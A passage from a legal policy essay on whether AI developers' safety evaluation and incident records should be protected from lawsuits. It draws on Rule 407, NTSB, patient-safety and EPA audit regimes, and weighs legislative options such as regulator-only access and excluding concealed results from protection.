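Under the rule, a claimant suing over the Hugging Face attack can't prove negligence simply by showing that OpenAI tightened its controls in August. But if OpenAI claims that it couldn't have built those controls in July, the federal rule lets her use the improvement to show that it could have. Later improvements are also admissible for other purposes, such as deciding whether California still needs an injunction. The rule doesn't protect the 5 July repairs in a case about the break-in, because OpenAI made them before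 it happened.

The test report itself usually remains admissible. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a manufacturer had analyzed why its logging machine caught fire. A federal appeals court held that Rule 407 didn't exclude the analysis, because finding the cause of a fire doesn't make the machine safer. Many federal courts take the same view. If OpenAI replayed its July logs and found that an alarm should have sounded, a judge might admit that finding but exclude evidence of the company's decision to install the alarm.

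Rule 407 therefore protects a developer that fixes a problem but not one that only investigates it. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't remove the fear that leads lawyers to discourage written reports.

### What other fields protect

American law gives special treatment to safety information in several other fields, though each design protects something different.

| Design | What it shields | What it leaves open |
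|---|---|---|
| Accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The board's report, including its conclusion on probable cause, in civil damages suits | Investigators' factual reports, and the airline's or manufacturer's own records |
| Patient-safety work product | Material that hospitals prepare for a registered patient-safety organization | Medical records, and material the hospital keeps separately |
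| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audit policy | The company, from part or all of a penalty | The facts, lawsuits by private parties, and recovery of the money saved by breaking the rules |

The NTSB rule keeps a government investigator's opinion from deciding a private lawsuit. It gives a manufacturer no reason to hide or reveal its own tests, so it is a weak argument for protecting a developer's evaluation records. An equivalent rule for AI would bar an official finding about the cause of the Hugging Face attack from a damages suit but leave the logs available.

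Congress created the patient-safety protection in 2005 so that hospitals could share their mistakes and learn from them. The inspector general of the federal health department reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient-safety organization, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. That suggests hospitals will use a protected system, but it doesn't show how many reports they would have made without one. The protection has also led to disputes about which documents it covers. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that if state law required a hospital to keep certain reports, the hospital couldn't withhold them just by putting them into the protected system. A similar statute for AI would need to exclude from protection the transcripts and results that developers must keep anyway.

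The EPA's policy dates from 1995. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, corrects it, normally within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. The policy doesn't cover violations found through monitoring the law already required, or violations that caused serious actual harm.

Research on the policy is discouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and often involved paperwork. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action. Leniency may therefore work mainly when a company believes the government might find the problem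 anyway.

The evidence on reporting is more encouraging in aviation. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, and the system receives more than 100,000 reports a year. But a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude has much less at stake than a company reporting that its model can attack a bank. Nobody knows, either, how many pilots would report without the protection.

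### Choices for AI

American law already comes close to letting regulators and claimants use every record of ordinary pre-release tests. The reasoning in *Dowling* supports this approach, as does Kierans and colleagues' argument that documentation protects careful developers. The best argument against it is the evidence from cybersecurity that people stop writing things down when records can be used against them. Legislators could partly address this by specifying what a record must contain, as New York's original RAISE Act did, but no statute can make engineers share tentative concerns by email.

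A legislature could instead reserve the records for regulators. This might appeal to developers that fear private lawsuits more than government supervision. Congress partly did this for cybersecurity in 2022, when it provided that reporting an incident under a new federal law wouldn't waive privilege. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they often withheld documents from regulators because private claimants might obtain them, so keeping the records from those claimants could give regulators better information. But injured people would then depend on an agency that might lack the staff or the will to act. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that companies can influence a single agency more easily than courts in many states.

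Protection for results that a developer promptly discloses and acts on has more support among researchers, though they favor different versions.

- Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a statute could treat investigating and documenting a risk as evidence that the developer wasn't negligent.
- Schwarcz and colleagues would make the investigation of a cyber incident confidential even without a lawyer, but require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis.
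- Kierans and colleagues propose federal certification of good safety practices, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

The best argument against such protection is that developers would do just enough to qualify for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a shield from liability for following set standards could reduce the incentive to exceed them, which would be a serious problem while AI safety methods are still developing. The EPA's experience suggests that companies might also disclose their smallest problems and keep quiet about the largest. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a liability cap also has a weakness, because it limits what the company pays without limiting the damage.

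Treating a developer's prompt action as evidence of care is safer than excluding the test record or granting immunity, because the jury would still see the warning and could decide that a token safeguard wasn't enough. But this approach gives the developer less certainty, so it may do less to encourage candor.

A legislature could exclude concealed results from whatever protection it grants. The EPA's policy already gives no reduction to a company that doesn't report its violation. This is the easiest of the four options to defend in principle, but it requires a clear definition of concealment. OpenAI had publicly reported only some of the incidents that it admitted to California. The state might call that concealment, while OpenAI might answer that the rest were too minor or too poorly understood to publish. Without a rule on which results to disclose and by when, one developer might overwhelm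 its regulator with harmless anomalies, while another might define "incident" so narrowly that it reported almost none.
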